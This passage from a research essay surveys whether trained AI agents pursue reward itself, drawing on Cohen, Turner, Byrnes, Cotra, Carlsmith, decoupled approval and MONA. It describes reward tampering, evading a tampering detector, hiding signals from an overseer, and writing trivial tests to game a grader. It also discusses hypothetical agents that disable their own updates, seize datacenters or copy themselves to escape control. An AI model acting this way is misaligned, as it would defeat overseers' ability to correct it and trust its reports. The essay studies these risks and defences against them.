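Cohen's more substantial reply is that the agent in his series of video games must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, or it could never tell what counts as success in a new game. In the Hear This Idea interview, he suggests dropping the word "reward" and asking what that observation is. It might be the score at the bottom of the screen for an agent that plays Mario, or hearing the user say something like "perfect, that's great" for a chatbot. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical channel,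 so the Mario agent could tamper with its view of the score, and the chatbot with what its microphone picks up. Cohen also thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

Cohen counts an agent as deliberately optimizing reward as long as it uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motives. The agent might chase a high score because it likes games, is competitive or has an odd obsession with points. Similarly, if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we wouldn't need to know why he wanted to get in to predict that he would go to jail.

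The motive does matter, though, once the agent discovers that it can cheat. An agent that likes games and an agent that is obsessed with points play alike until one of them finds a way to edit the score. An experiment can disprove an agent's belief about the source of its reward, but it can't disprove a goal. After holding the paper in front of the camera, an agent could accept that its reward follows the camera's image and still want the magic box to show a high number. Cohen's terminology excludes this agent, because he uses "reward" to mean whatever the agent is trying to maximize. That usage suits a program built to maximize the reward it observes, but Turner disputes that it suits a trained network.

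The objection therefore still holds for an agent whose goals are already set when it learns where reward comes from. It also holds for an agent that treats the score as fallible evidence of what the game's designers intended, since such an agent can dismiss a score it forged. Cohen's reply holds for an agent that has to discover its task as it goes and treats the observation itself as the standard of success.

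Even where the objection succeeds, it is only partly reassuring. An agent that cares about working programs may still want to control its reward, because reward causes the updates that could change what it cares about. In the update formula from the first section, the weight on each attempt is its reward minus the average, so if all the attempts at a task get the same reward, the agent doesn't change. An agent that wanted to keep its goals could therefore write any number into the register, as long as it wrote the same one every time, while a reward-seeker would write the highest number it could. Discovering that an agent had tampered with its register would not by itself show whether the agent had a proximal goal.

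### The score without cheating

Cohen claims that the agents that succeed across many new games will be those that consider different sources of reward and then act to maximize the reward they predict. A critic replied that many people who are good at video games are a counterexample, because they would take no pleasure in a high score they had typed in. They want the score they would have got without cheating.

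Suppose a player discovers that it can edit a game's score counter, and that the counter determines its reward.

| What the player does | Reward | Score without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 800 | 800 |
| Plays badly | 200 | 200 |
| Plays badly and sets the counter to 9,999 | 9,999 | 200 |

A player that wants reward and a player that wants an honest score rank the top two rows the same way and disagree only about the bottom one, so ordinary play doesn't distinguish them.

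Another critic used this kind of case to argue that reward-maximizers are not the best players. A reward-maximizer clever enough to edit the counter will do so and stop playing well. One that isn't clever enough will lose to a more skillful agent that cares about the game itself. The second half of this argument is weak, because a reward-maximizer that can't cheat has every reason to play as well as it can. If the two agents are equally skilled, they should do equally well.

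Cohen thinks his claim is hardly an assumption. He says that if the games are varied enough, an agent that does well at all of them deserves to be described as aiming for predicted reward. The critic answered that deciding what words mean is a kind of assumption. People want a successful agent to do the right thing, and by Cohen's own argument an advanced reward-maximizer would not.

The two sides use different standards of success. The game designers would rate the honest player above the one that edits the counter, but training selects by the number in the register, which is higher for the editor. If the agent sometimes edits the counter during training and nobody corrects the reward, training will favor editing, even though it makes the agent a worse player by the designers' standard. If the agent never edits the counter during training, an honest player and a reward-maximizer earn the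 same reward, so training does not select between them. The critics are right that skill at many games does not by itself imply a goal of maximizing reward, but they have not shown that training would produce honest players.

An honest player would be safer in one respect, because its target is hard to tamper with. It aims for the score it would have got without editing the counter, and editing the counter doesn't change that score. A critic asked Cohen what it would mean to intervene on such a hidden quantity. But how safe the agent is depends largely on what it regards as cheating. If it objected only to editing the counter, it would still exploit a bug that gave it endless points.

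The restriction might also be fragile. Redwood Research discusses models that seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. Such a model needs extra reasoning to decide when to stop seeking reward, and that reasoning may atrophy if training never requires it. Unlike simply liking the game, a goal of the form "get a high score, except by cheating" contains an exception, which could be lost in the same way if cheating never comes up.

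### A prior against the proximal model

Cohen accepts that an agent won't test the proximal model if it finds the model improbable enough, and he thinks this would be true of a chess program. He and his critics disagree about how many other agents are like the chess program.

Some researchers expect networks to have difficulty learning reward as a goal, because it is an abstract concept with little connection to anything a network observes. Others reply that AI systems learn only from their training data, and that reward is as central to training as the rest of the data. Coding agents offer some support for both views. A coding agent never sees the number in the register, but it works with test files every day, and developers first trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, some of which explains how graders and reinforcement learning work. It can therefore easily represent the concept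 of a grader's score. That makes the proximal model easy to think of and fairly easy to believe, but it doesn't follow that a network will readily adopt a high score as its goal.

An agent can also get evidence against its prior by accident, without running a test. In the earlier example, a prior disadvantage of a little over 12 bits for the proximal model was enough to stop an agent that cared about 10,000 steps from testing it. If that agent could see its grader's random mistakes, at the 2% rate used before, about 85 episodes would give it enough evidence against the outcome hypothesis to cancel the disadvantage. The chess program would get almost no such evidence, because the code that decides who won practically never gets it wrong.

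The objection is therefore sound for narrow agents with reliable graders, but much weaker for an agent that understands computers and regularly sees its graders make mistakes. Cohen treats the prior as something developers could work on. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says that an agent that just wants to do its task must have an enormous inductive bias in favor of that goal, and that putting it this way helps developers ask how to create such a bias or notice that a system lacks it.

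### Agents that never see their reward

The planner that Cohen and colleagues analyze observes its reward, whereas a language model in a standard training run never does.

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which builds on Turner's, argues that reward selects models and is not something they receive. It disputes a common story about deception, in which people give a model reward when they approve of its actions and the model learns to deceive them to get more. One of the podcast's hosts explained the idea to Cohen using dogs. Instead of giving a dog treats for a trick, a breeder could choose the dog that did the trick best from a litter of ten and breed from it. Later generations would be good at the trick without learning that anyone was selecting them for it.

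A version of the experimentation argument that relies on selection instead of reasoning still applies to such a model.

| | Planner that observes its reward | Network trained by policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | Hypotheses about the source of reward | Tendencies to act in one way or another |
| What separates the links | A test that the agent chooses because the information is worth the cost | An episode in which the agent happens to act so that the links diverge |
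| What happens next | The agent sees its reward and revises its beliefs | The stored number makes the actions in that episode more or less likely |
| Effect of a divergence that never happens | It can still shape the agent's plans | It adds nothing to the update |

In the accounts bug from the first section, one such episode could have a strong effect. The agent's four attempts earned rewards of 1.9, 1.5, 0.6 and −0.4. Suppose that in the last attempt the agent had overwritten the register with a 10 instead of running out of time. The average reward would then rise from 0.9 to 3.5. The update would reinforce the tampering with a weight of 6.5 and discourage the two patches that passed the tests, with weights of −1.6 and −2.0. If the register could hold nothing above 2, the effect would be much milder, with the tampering getting a weight of 0.5 and the best honest patch a weight of 0.4.

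The network doesn't need to see the 10, or to have any idea why it acted as it did, for this to happen. But the attempt has to occur. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of overwriting the register, and training lasts for 100,000 episodes. The expected number of occurrences is

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1

and there is about a 90% chance that it never happens at all. In that case no update ever reinforces tampering, however large the reward would have been. A planner in the same position could work out that tampering pays and do it on purpose. Even a single occurrence might not lead to much. If the update made tampering ten times as likely, the expected number of occurrences in another 100,000 episodes would still be only 1.

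At higher rates, reinforcement compounds, because each reinforced episode makes the next one more likely. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance would come up about 100 times in the same training run, even before any reinforcement. Reward hacks are often at least this likely. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models trained with a flawed reward and a standard policy-gradient method learned to hack at a high rate, and penalizing the detectable hacks led them to switch to undetectable ones.

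Commenters disagree about how rare tampering would be in practice. One with a background in computer security thought that an agent of roughly human ability could very probably cheat the training software that developers use today. Another didn't deny this, but would be surprised if an agent cheated unless its training led it almost directly to the opportunity, because training adjusts the agent's existing habits and the agent isn't searching for more reward. The one-in-a-million figure fits an agent of this kind. An agent that was already looking for ways to raise its score would find the register far more often, but something other than the experiment would have to explain why it was looking.

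An agent may come to value working programs early in training, while the outcome, the test, the score and the reward signal still agree. If it later understands that it could overwrite the register, it may refuse, like the monk. The training data would then contain no tampering to reinforce, and the agent would keep its original goal. But language models choose their words and actions partly at random, so the agent may sometimes tamper anyway, and this protection fails if that happens often enough.

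### Errors the agent can exploit

Grading errors are far more common than tampering. At a 2% error rate, 100,000 episodes would contain about 2,000 errors. One critic of Turner's thesis argues that limited exploration could leave an agent with the goal of completing the task rather than getting reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. They rarely do, and when they differ, an agent that considers what will be rewarded should do better than one that just tries to do the task, so training should select for it.

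This is right for some errors and wrong for others. A Bayesian observer learns from every error, including random ones, which is how 20 mistakes in 1,000 episodes added up to 141 bits. Policy-gradient training favors the proximal reading only when an agent can gain from the errors. Take a bug that the agent manages to fix 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. If the grader gets a random 2% of verdicts wrong, an honest attempt earns

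0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31

on average. An agent that cares only about approval can't tell when the mistakes will come, so it also does its best to fix the bug, and also earns 0.31. Training has no reason to prefer either of them.

Now suppose the grader's mistakes are regular, and it approves any broken patch that comes with a long explanation. An agent that tries to fix the bug and writes a short note earns 0.3, while one that aims for approval and always adds a long explanation earns 1. Every batch of attempts that includes both approaches will push the agent towards long explanations.

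Errors like this separate the outcome from the grader's score, but the number in the register still matches the score. The policy-gradient form of the experimentation argument therefore gives some reason to expect behavior that fits the test result or the score, but hardly any to expect behavior that fits the register. Cohen's planner could trace the chain all the way to the register because it could choose to test each link. In the long-explanation case, training may strengthen only a habit of writing long explanations.

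### When an episode that never happened still counts

The rule that unsampled episodes have no effect depends on the training method. Cohen's answer to a host's question about evolution illustrates this. Yudkowsky also used evolution as evidence that selecting for a quantity need not produce agents that pursue it. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that is still shaping humans. Given many more generations, he would expect more people to explicitly try to maximize their genetic fitness. He expects future training algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that get less reward.

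He also points out that evolution selects only on lives that people have lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, test a policy there and correct it in advance. In the same way, it could simulate an episode in which the agent overwrites the register, and reinforce the tampering even if the agent had never done it.

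This is a good reply for algorithms that train on imagined episodes, but the update formula in the first section uses only real ones. Several of Turner's critics similarly argue that his thesis covers simple policy-gradient methods but not agents that plan with a model of the world. Turner accepts that programs with built-in planning, such as AIXI, are exceptions, but he doesn't expect developers to reach human-level AI that way. Not every planner would pursue the stored number, either. DeepMind's MuZero, which plans its moves in games with a learned model, searches for plans that score well on its own estimate of future reward. If it had never experienced tampering, its estimate of the reward from tampering might be far too high or far too low.

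Language models can also use other information they get while working as a substitute for seeing their reward. Cohen discusses a game agent that always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen during training. If the star then appears on the left, a rational agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, the star or the right-hand edge, and adjust according to the result. Some experimental agents can't adjust because they no longer see any reward after training, and he expects this to limit their usefulness. A coding agent, however, can read the user's request, run some tests and see which ones fail. Within a long episode it can try things out much as Cohen's planner does, with the test output in place of the reward. It can learn what makes a test pass, including editing the test file, but it learns nothing about the number in the register.

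Finally, a network could arrive at the proximal reading without ever encountering or imagining a divergence between the links. Redwood Research suggests that training may favor simple, general goals. If "get a high score" is one of them, inductive bias could select it. An agent that acquired the goal this way might tamper the first time it saw a safe opportunity, even if it had never done so in training.

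## Can training fix an agent's goal on the outcome itself?

Some researchers think training could give an AI agent a goal about something in the world before the agent works out where its reward comes from. The agent would then be in the same position as the monk in the previous section, who already had his values when he learned what narcotics would do to him.

### A training story about diamonds

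Turner tells the most detailed story of this kind in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), in which developers train an AI system that goes on to make a great many diamonds. Diamonds are much simpler than human values, but they still test whether training can give an agent a goal about a particular thing in its environment, which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to do. The system in the story kills everyone, and Turner isn't recommending the project, but he counts the training as a success because the system's goal was diamonds and not some accidental substitute. He also says he made up many of the details.

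Turner describes an agent's values as a collection of "shards", which are learned influences on its decisions. Each shard becomes active in particular situations. For example, a person might want pretzels only when a bag is nearby. The developers in the story want the diamond shard to be the strongest and to be active in almost every situation.

Training begins without rewards. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

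Next, the developers use a policy-gradient method to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", because the network already has those concepts. A rule about shiny objects would earn the same reward, so the developers also penalize the robot for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. At this stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to get reward or to protect some other goal.

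At first the robot only has to walk up to a diamond, but later it has to win at simulated chess or find its way through real mazes. Each task ends with the robot near a diamond, so rewards strengthen the diamond shard in every task, along with the skills specific to that task. This is the invariance premise from the first section, with a diamond in place of success. The developers also reward the robot for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to a certainty of two, so that it will seek more diamonds on average and not settle for a few.

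Eventually the agent learns how its training works. Turner expects it to then acquire a reward shard, which favors outcomes such as a high number in the reward register. But he expects this shard to be weak, because the diamond shard already leads the agent to actions that are rewarded, so the new shard can do little to increase reward.

Finally, the agent realizes that further updates could change what it wants. Much like a current-RF planner, it judges such a change by its present values and concludes that it would end up with fewer diamonds. So it either monitors its network for changes and undoes any it finds by restoring an earlier copy, or sets its own learning rate to zero. The developers' rewards then no longer shape its goal.

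### How much a head start could matter

The contrast cases can rule out sapphires as the robot's goal but not the reward register, because the register also held a high number whenever approaching a diamond earned the robot a reward. Cohen's objection to marking false rewards with a button applies here too, since any example the developers add works through the same register. The story therefore depends on the diamond shard becoming strong before a reward shard can compete with it.

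Turner gives no equations for this, but a toy model illustrates the idea. Suppose the agent approaches a diamond with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + r))

where d is the strength of the diamond shard and r the strength of the reward shard. An approach earns 1 and anything else earns 0. When both concepts are active as the agent decides, policy-gradient training raises d and r at the same rate, which is proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose that d and r start at zero, and that training stops when the agent approaches 99.9% of the time, which requires d + r to reach about 6.9.

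| When the reward concept becomes active | Final d | Final r |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| After d has reached 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

In the bottom row, the agent already approaches diamonds 98% of the time by the time the reward concept appears, and each update is about a fourteenth of its original size, so the agent develops a weak reward shard, as Turner predicts. In the top row, the agent ends up equally drawn to diamonds and reward.

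The head start works only because the agent has little more reward to gain. If it finds a way to earn more without a diamond, such as overwriting the register or exploiting a grader's regular errors, training will strengthen r alone. An early goal is safe only if the agent declines to use such exploits or training doesn't reward them.

### Objections to the diamond story

One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubts that the order of learning matters much in large networks. As networks grow, each update changes the parameters less, and the effects of the updates come closer to adding up, which would make their order irrelevant. The commenter suspects that very large networks behave roughly like Bayesian learners, which strengthen every hypothesis that fits the data rather than building on whichever succeeded first. But developers usually train larger networks on more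 data, which might preserve the effect of order, and the commenter is unsure of the net result.

In a related exchange, Turner replied that the order in which an agent learns things must matter in at least some cases. If an agent cares about diamonds, finds out about its training and immediately sets its learning rate to zero, no later reward can make it care about anything else. That is correct, but it applies only once the agent can control its own training. Until then, further training could still change what it cares about.

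Language models also learn in a less favorable order than Turner's robot, because they read about graders and reinforcement learning before any reward-based training begins. This doesn't automatically put them in the top row of the table, because a network can have a concept without using it to decide how to edit a file. A model that regularly reasons about how a grader will judge its work is closer to the top row. Developers could remove text about graders and reinforcement learning from the training data, but Turner expects a capable agent to find that information elsewhere.

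Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, expects the robot to acquire a jumble of other goals, about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. He thinks Turner's account of reflection doesn't help, because an agent can notice that it has several shards without settling on the right one. He also expects that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that never really learns to think. Turner answers that the stray goals could exist alongside the diamond goal without replacing it. But he agrees that the diamond shard may be hard to form properly, and regards this as one of the main ways his proposal could fail.

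Other critics worry about mistakes in the rewards. If the developers regularly mistook a certain kind of fake for a diamond, a robot that approached whatever they took for a diamond would earn more reward than one that approached only real diamonds. Turner thinks occasional mistakes would do little harm, because they would only slightly strengthen some unrelated habit, such as turning around near walls. The rewards also need to be accurate only in situations the robot encounters, and only until it can protect its own values. He has in mind 50 to 1,000 early trials, which people could plausibly label carefully. Accurate rewards are harder to ensure in coding tasks, where many tests are faulty.

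A diamond is also a visible object that developers can place at the end of every task. A working program, a valid proof and a good sonnet have no such object in common, only the fact that the agent did what the task required, which is much more abstract for a shard to form around. Turner acknowledges that the story would be harder to tell for human values, but thinks it would still be possible.

### What the agent was thinking of when the reward arrived

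Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might be given safe motivations, reaches a related conclusion in *Reward button alignment* (2025) by considering a different kind of agent. These agents plan with a model of the world and judge each plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how good the plan is. They don't directly use the reward function, which programmers write, to choose a plan. The reward function affects an agent only after it carries out a plan, when the value function adjusts to match the reward received.

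In simplified form, the adjustment is

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

where V is the value of whatever gets credit for the reward and α is the learning rate. With a reward of 1, an α of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, V rises to 0.5 after one reward, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Byrnes accordingly thinks that an agent of this kind needs only a few rewards to acquire a strong desire, just as a person can taste one excellent restaurant meal and then plan skillfully to go back.

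Credit assignment is the process that determines what gets this increase. On Byrnes's account, it tends to pick out noticeable events in the world that reliably come just before the reward. He illustrates this with a physical button on a wall that gives the agent a reward when someone presses it. To make the agent want the button pressed, developers should

- wait until the agent understands the world fairly well;
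- turn off other sources of reward, or keep them much smaller;
- let the agent see the button, for example through a video feed;
- press it a few times, because telling the agent about the button isn't enough;
- keep their promises about when they will press it.

The developers could then offer to press the button in return for work. Byrnes imagines giving the agent $100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion and a year of checks finds no lawbreaking. He calls this a terrible plan overall, because a capable enough agent would rather take control of the button, and would probably want to kill most or all people so that they couldn't interfere. It might also force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. Byrnes says he can't predict which, because it depends on how the value function generalizes to plans the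 agent has never tried.

The button is in the middle of the reward chain, after a person has judged the work and before the wire and the register. If Byrnes is right, an agent's goal can attach to a link in the middle and stay there. Turner denies that a trained agent must want reward, and Byrnes describes how developers could make an agent want something close to it, so their views are compatible.

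### From the button to the wire

A reader objected in an online discussion that such a goal would be too fragile. The reader argued that a less intelligent agent would enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed, while a smarter one would care about the real button. But an agent slightly smarter than that would realize that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and would start to care about the wire.

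Byrnes replied that knowing about the wire isn't enough to make the agent want to use it, because what it wants depends on what it has experienced. He assumes that the agent understands buttons well and keeps a drawer of them for its own projects. The table applies his account to four events, for an agent that keeps learning.

| What happens | Does reward follow? | Effect on the agent's values |
|---|---|---|
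| The agent does good work, but nobody presses the button | no | The work loses value |
| The agent watches a video of someone pressing the button | no | The video loses value |
| Someone presses the button | yes | The press keeps its value |
| The agent breaks open the wall and shorts the wire | yes | Shorting the wire gains value |

Once the agent had shorted the wire, it would be hooked and would want to do it again. Beforehand, though, it judges the plan by the values it already has, and by those values the plan is bad, because it would bypass the button and leave an agent that no longer cared about the button. Many people refuse addictive drugs for the same reason. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function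 to agree with their value function.

The agent therefore drifts from the button to the wire when it tries the wire, perhaps by accident or out of curiosity. Cohen's planner would try the wire on purpose, because it judges plans by predicted reward and the test has a high expected value. Byrnes's agent judges plans by learned value, so it may have no reason to run the test. The two accounts disagree about how the agent plans, and both could be right about different agents.

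However, experience favours the later links in the chain. When the chain breaks, links before the break lose value because no reward follows them, while links after it keep or gain value. An agent that explored enough would tend to shift its values towards the register, and little would shift them back. Byrnes accepts that control of one's own reward is an attractor in this sense, and denies only that an agent must end up there.

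Developers could also hide the reward button. Byrnes describes an agent that writes an email and presses "send". The developers pause the agent, read the email, choose a score and then restart the agent, which receives the reward immediately. To the agent, the reward seems to follow directly from sending a good email, and there is no visible button to credit instead. Byrnes compares the result to the satisfaction of swallowing food when hungry. But keeping the agent from valuing the button doesn't ensure that it learns the goal the developers wanted. Byrnes still thinks the plan is bad, because he expects the agent to want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

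Standard training of language models also hides the reward, but it assigns credit more crudely, giving every action in an episode the same weight. It strengthens whatever reasoning the model does in its successful episodes, whether that reasoning is about the user's accounts or about what the tests will check.

### Taking rewards from the world

Another way to aim at the outcome is to measure it directly. In 2025, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that future agents should learn mainly from experience, with rewards drawn from quantities such as profit, exam results or a user's heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's request. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would correct the network over time.

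Byrnes replied in April 2025 that these signals are still measurements. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise. An agent whose goal is a good Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. In the reward chain, Silver and Sutton replace the grader's opinion with a test result, which is one link closer to the outcome but still not the outcome itself.

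Byrnes doesn't think the user's feedback solves this, because an agent can also force or manipulate people into giving good feedback. Letting the network choose among reward functions built from 100 signals doesn't help, however skillfully it chooses, if every one of those functions would make a powerful agent dangerous. He still thinks a solution probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but he says nobody yet has a reward function that would reliably produce an agent like that.

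He does grant that rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might remove the motive for elaborate schemes. Two methods from DeepMind develop this idea and use a person's judgment to account for the long-term effects that such rewards leave out.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used a supervisor who rates each action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can then optimize each rating separately, without adding up future rewards. But an action may still corrupt its own rating. If pressing a button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives, the agent will learn to press it.

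Decoupling separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The update changes only the probability of k:

change in θ = α × (rating received for k) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. It starts out equally likely to do either.

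| | Rating received for working | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works | 1 | 0 |
| The agent tampers | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent gets ratings only for what it does, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. The decoupled agent sees all four cases equally often. The extra 10 raises both averages by 5, so working stays ahead by 1, the true difference.

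Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general for policy gradients, as long as the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the corruption's expected contribution to the update is its average size multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

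Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate the assumption about corruption. Suppose that, in the example, tampering added 10 to the rating only when the agent asked about tampering, as it might if the agent had persuaded the supervisor that tampering was good. The average rating would then be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so decoupling would fail.

They tested the method in REALab, a set of simulated 3D environments in which the agent can physically disturb its own feedback. Each register stores a number as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block changes the next piece of feedback, and moving the other changes all the feedback that follows. In the main task, small apples worth 1 lie in a large room, and an apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best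 strategy is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback ever differed from its correct value by more than 10. The table shows how often each agent tampered once training had settled, and how much true reward it earned. The agents in the first four rows used value-based methods such as Q-learning, which estimate how good each action is, while those in the last two used policy gradients.

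| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent whose reward bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary agent that gets its reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

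The agent in the top row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Much of the improvement came from the short horizon alone. Even without decoupling, the approval agents tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. The results are averages over two training runs, with more variation for the agent in the second row.

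Penalizing detected tampering did not work as a substitute. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught almost all of an ordinary agent's tampering, then penalized a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to nudge the two blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupled approval stops training from strengthening tampering, but it doesn't train the agent to dislike tampering. The simulated supervisor in REALab didn't take tampering into account, and the agents mostly ignored the blocks. The method also doesn't establish that an agent cares about apples. It strengthens whatever behavior the supervisor rates highly, and in REALab the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so high ratings and apples almost always went together. An agent that valued apples would have learned the same behavior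 as one that valued approval.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Five years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied a similar idea to reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now in order to collect reward later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses its action at each step to maximize the current reward plus all expected future rewards. A MONA agent maximizes

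r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer when the agent takes it.

The MONA paper analyzes its training method with the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used for planners. An ordinary agent has a reason to influence every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has a reason to influence only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

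One experiment takes place in a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The developers want only one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. But the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then get both boxes into the hole. If the honest plan took 10 steps and the hack took 30, they would earn

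honest plan: 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

hack: 2 − 30 × 0.01 = 1.70

These step counts are only illustrative, but the hack increases total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent with a long horizon blocked the camera, while the MONA agent, which looks only one step ahead, pushed a single box into the hole as intended. Blocking the camera gives an immediate reward of −0.01, and the overseer doesn't consider it useful.

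They also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to do the task honestly. With noisy approval, the most short-sighted agents failed to finish the task, agents with somewhat longer horizons did it honestly, and those with the longest horizons blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good results without the hack. But the approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the experiment shows what a good overseer could achieve but doesn't show how easy it is to find one. The agent was a table of numbers calculated for each state, too simple to have a concept of boxes or reward.

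In another experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better, because the reward for passing could no longer reinforce writing easy tests. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so the model could still have written a program that looked up the expected answers.

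MONA fails if the approval depends on the outcome. In a simulated loan office, the model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time, so the model could earn more reward by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to do this through tone, describing the same finances more warmly for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA prevented this when the approval depended only on the rewritten text. But the hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval.

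MONA therefore protects against tampering by keeping later outcomes out of the training signal. It reinforces steps that look promising to the overseer, and an agent could take those steps because it wants the task done or because it wants approval. It also doesn't change any goal the model got from somewhere else. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

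Both methods might still help an agent that had already formed a goal about the outcome, as in Turner's story, because they would remove some of the rewards for tampering that could later weaken that goal. But the agent learns only strategies that an overseer can appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. Byrnes considers it too limiting for advanced systems, because he thinks real general intelligence will probably need long-term goals, though he considers them dangerous.

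## Which proximal target would a trained model pursue, and does it matter?

If training doesn't make a model pursue the outcome, the model may instead pursue a more proximal target, such as passing the test, getting a high score or receiving the reward signal. Researchers who write about "reward-seeking" often mean different targets. The difference is hardly visible during ordinary training, but it matters when the model can achieve one target without the others, or when developers stop computing a reward.

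### One word, several targets

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback and then puts many copies of it to work on research. If Alex maximizes reward, it might care about the number that a datacenter records for the episode, which a powerful enough Alex could control by seizing the datacenter. It might instead care about certain people entering a high number, which it could get by taking them hostage, or about those people believing that it is doing a good job, which it could get by showing them invented logs and bug reports. Cotra expects that Alex would eventually have reason to take control under most of these interpretations, so on her account it matters little which one is right.

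In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands how developers evaluate it and aims to do well by some part of that process. He compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. He groups the parts together because they are closely correlated in training, but he expects models that value different parts to behave very differently in new situations. One might interfere with sensors, while another might manipulate its evaluators or alter a number in a database.

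Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish the content of a reward function from its physical implementation. If raters regularly reward answers that fit their false beliefs, a model may adopt the goal of being as convincing as possible. Better raters would remove the reason for that goal, but not for what the paper calls a feedback-mechanism-related goal, such as minimizing the loss variable in the training calculation, because tampering can earn a high reward under any reward function.

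Ngo and colleagues also suggest how training could strengthen such a goal before any tampering occurs. A model that exploits grading flaws when it predicts that nobody will notice is reasoning about its feedback, and training reinforces that reasoning.

### Past the stored number

The number stored in the reward register determines how strongly training reinforces each action, which affects which habits the network learns and whether developers deploy the model. Redwood Research argues that a model could aim at any of these later effects, and calls models that aim at reward or something close to it "fitness-seekers".

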